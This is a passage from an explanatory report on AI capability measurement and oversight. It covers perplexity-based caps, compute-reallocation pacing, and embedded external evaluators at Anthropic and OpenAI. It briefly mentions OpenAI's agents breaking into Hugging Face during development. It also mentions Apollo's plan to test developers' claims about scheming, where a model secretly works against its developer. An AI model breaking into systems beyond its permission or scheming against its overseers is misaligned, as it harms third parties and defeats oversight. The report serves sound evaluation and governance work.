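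He also published OpenAI's scores, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists with the abilities that appeared. The table's middle column converts each score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the actual next token.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
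| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A model starts to answer long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects more such abilities but does not know which |

OpenAI filled in the upper rows after seeing what its models could do. Pachocki acknowledges that it was hard to predict where each ability would appear, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A limit at 0.70 would stop developers before the range that worries him, but he chose that range by extrapolating from recent progress.

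Perplexity also misses much of the progress that comes from post-training and step-by-step reasoning, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A 2023 law forbidding any model slightly better than GPT-4 at prediction would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them. Mowshowitz still supports perplexity as one of several measures, and pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

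Pachocki says that the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach, is unknown, and that small gains near it could mean larger leaps in intelligence. Lowering a model's loss from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text for the test.

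Microsoft soon took up the idea. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two numbers are comparable because both models split text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using bits per byte for other companies. If two models have the same total loss of 80 on a 400-byte file, but one splits the file into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. The second looks worse, although both have a loss of about 0.29 bits per byte.

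Companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and says comparing models from the same company would be enough at first. He thinks restrictions that followed Anthropic's stock market listing may prevent it from publishing until 14 December.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and keep to it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, and Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate.

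Other research on prediction is less relevant to enforcing a cap. Academics who study the theory of deep learning mostly want to explain why large networks learn so well. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, seeks mathematical guarantees about how a system will behave. Such a guarantee might make a cap unnecessary for that system, but would provide little information about how capable the system is.

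### Tools for pacing

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from employees of leading AI companies, asked for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify the tools. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. On that reading, the signatories were asking for a way to measure capability, among other things. Lifland and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, wrote their first proposals in less than a week and call them tentative.

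Two members of that group have since worked out a method that avoids measuring capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record the chips, user, model and purpose of every computing job it runs. Auditors would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company would publish the share of computing in each category. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing without pacing and 20% with it.

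Dean and Larsen admit that a company could get round the basic version, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they are right, auditors could measure how a company divides its computing far more accurately than anyone can measure a time horizon. The 6% figure is still theoretical, and someone would have to decide which research counts as work on capabilities. A company with better ideas could also make faster progress by spending 20% of its computing on capabilities than a rival spending 66%.

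OpenAI thinks the law should require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and it published its own figures in *Research acceleration* in November. One survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. That is close to the 50% that Clymer and colleagues chose for their first threshold. But the researchers were guessing, and people who use a tool all day may overrate it.

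### Getting outsiders inside the companies

Outside evaluators can only measure what companies let them see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught the problem.

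On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the largest developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

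Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Without the designs, METR would find it harder to forecast what Anthropic's next model could do. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can redact confidential details, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions. Evaluators on a lower tier get less access and need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started on this tier, reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report.

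METR published the first large result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. METR was able to study three unreleased models. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which weakens the case for monitoring compute alone. Anthropic removed some evidence from the report, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to include a table describing what kind of evidence was removed, and it says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

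On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which were weaker than Altman's promise.

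AI companies still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits that refuse the companies' money need another source of funding. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay them.

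CNBC also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, evaluators working inside the company will learn less.

Most of these evaluators will assess risk rather than rate models on a capability scale. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to confirm or refute each of a developer's safety claims and publish the results. Apollo would start with claims about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. A regulator could use the same method to check a claim that a model is below a cap, once someone had defined the cap.

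### Work that nobody seems to be doing

A legal definition of general capability would need an agreed list of weighted cognitive tasks, and no organisation seems to be drawing one up. METR, Epoch AI and Hernández-Orallo's colleagues choose tasks for their own research. Scientists could advise on the list, but the weights would depend on what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

A regulator would also need several evaluators to test the same leading model without seeing one another's results. The spread between their results would show how much a verdict depends on the tester, a source of uncertainty that METR's confidence intervals leave out. The international network's 2024 exercise was a start, but it used a model that anyone could download, and nobody appears to run such trials regularly on the strongest models before release.

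No one seems to collect sealed forecasts from developers before they train a model, despite OpenAI's hopes in 2023. Pachocki publicly expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't name any, so nobody could check whether he was right.

The most neglected problem seems to be finding the level of general capability at which people would lose control, which Miotti's safety factor requires. Open Philanthropy came closest to commissioning this work when it asked how to set measurable thresholds for the lowest level of ability that enables serious harm. But it mainly had in mind dangers such as hacking, for which evaluators can compare a model with human attackers.
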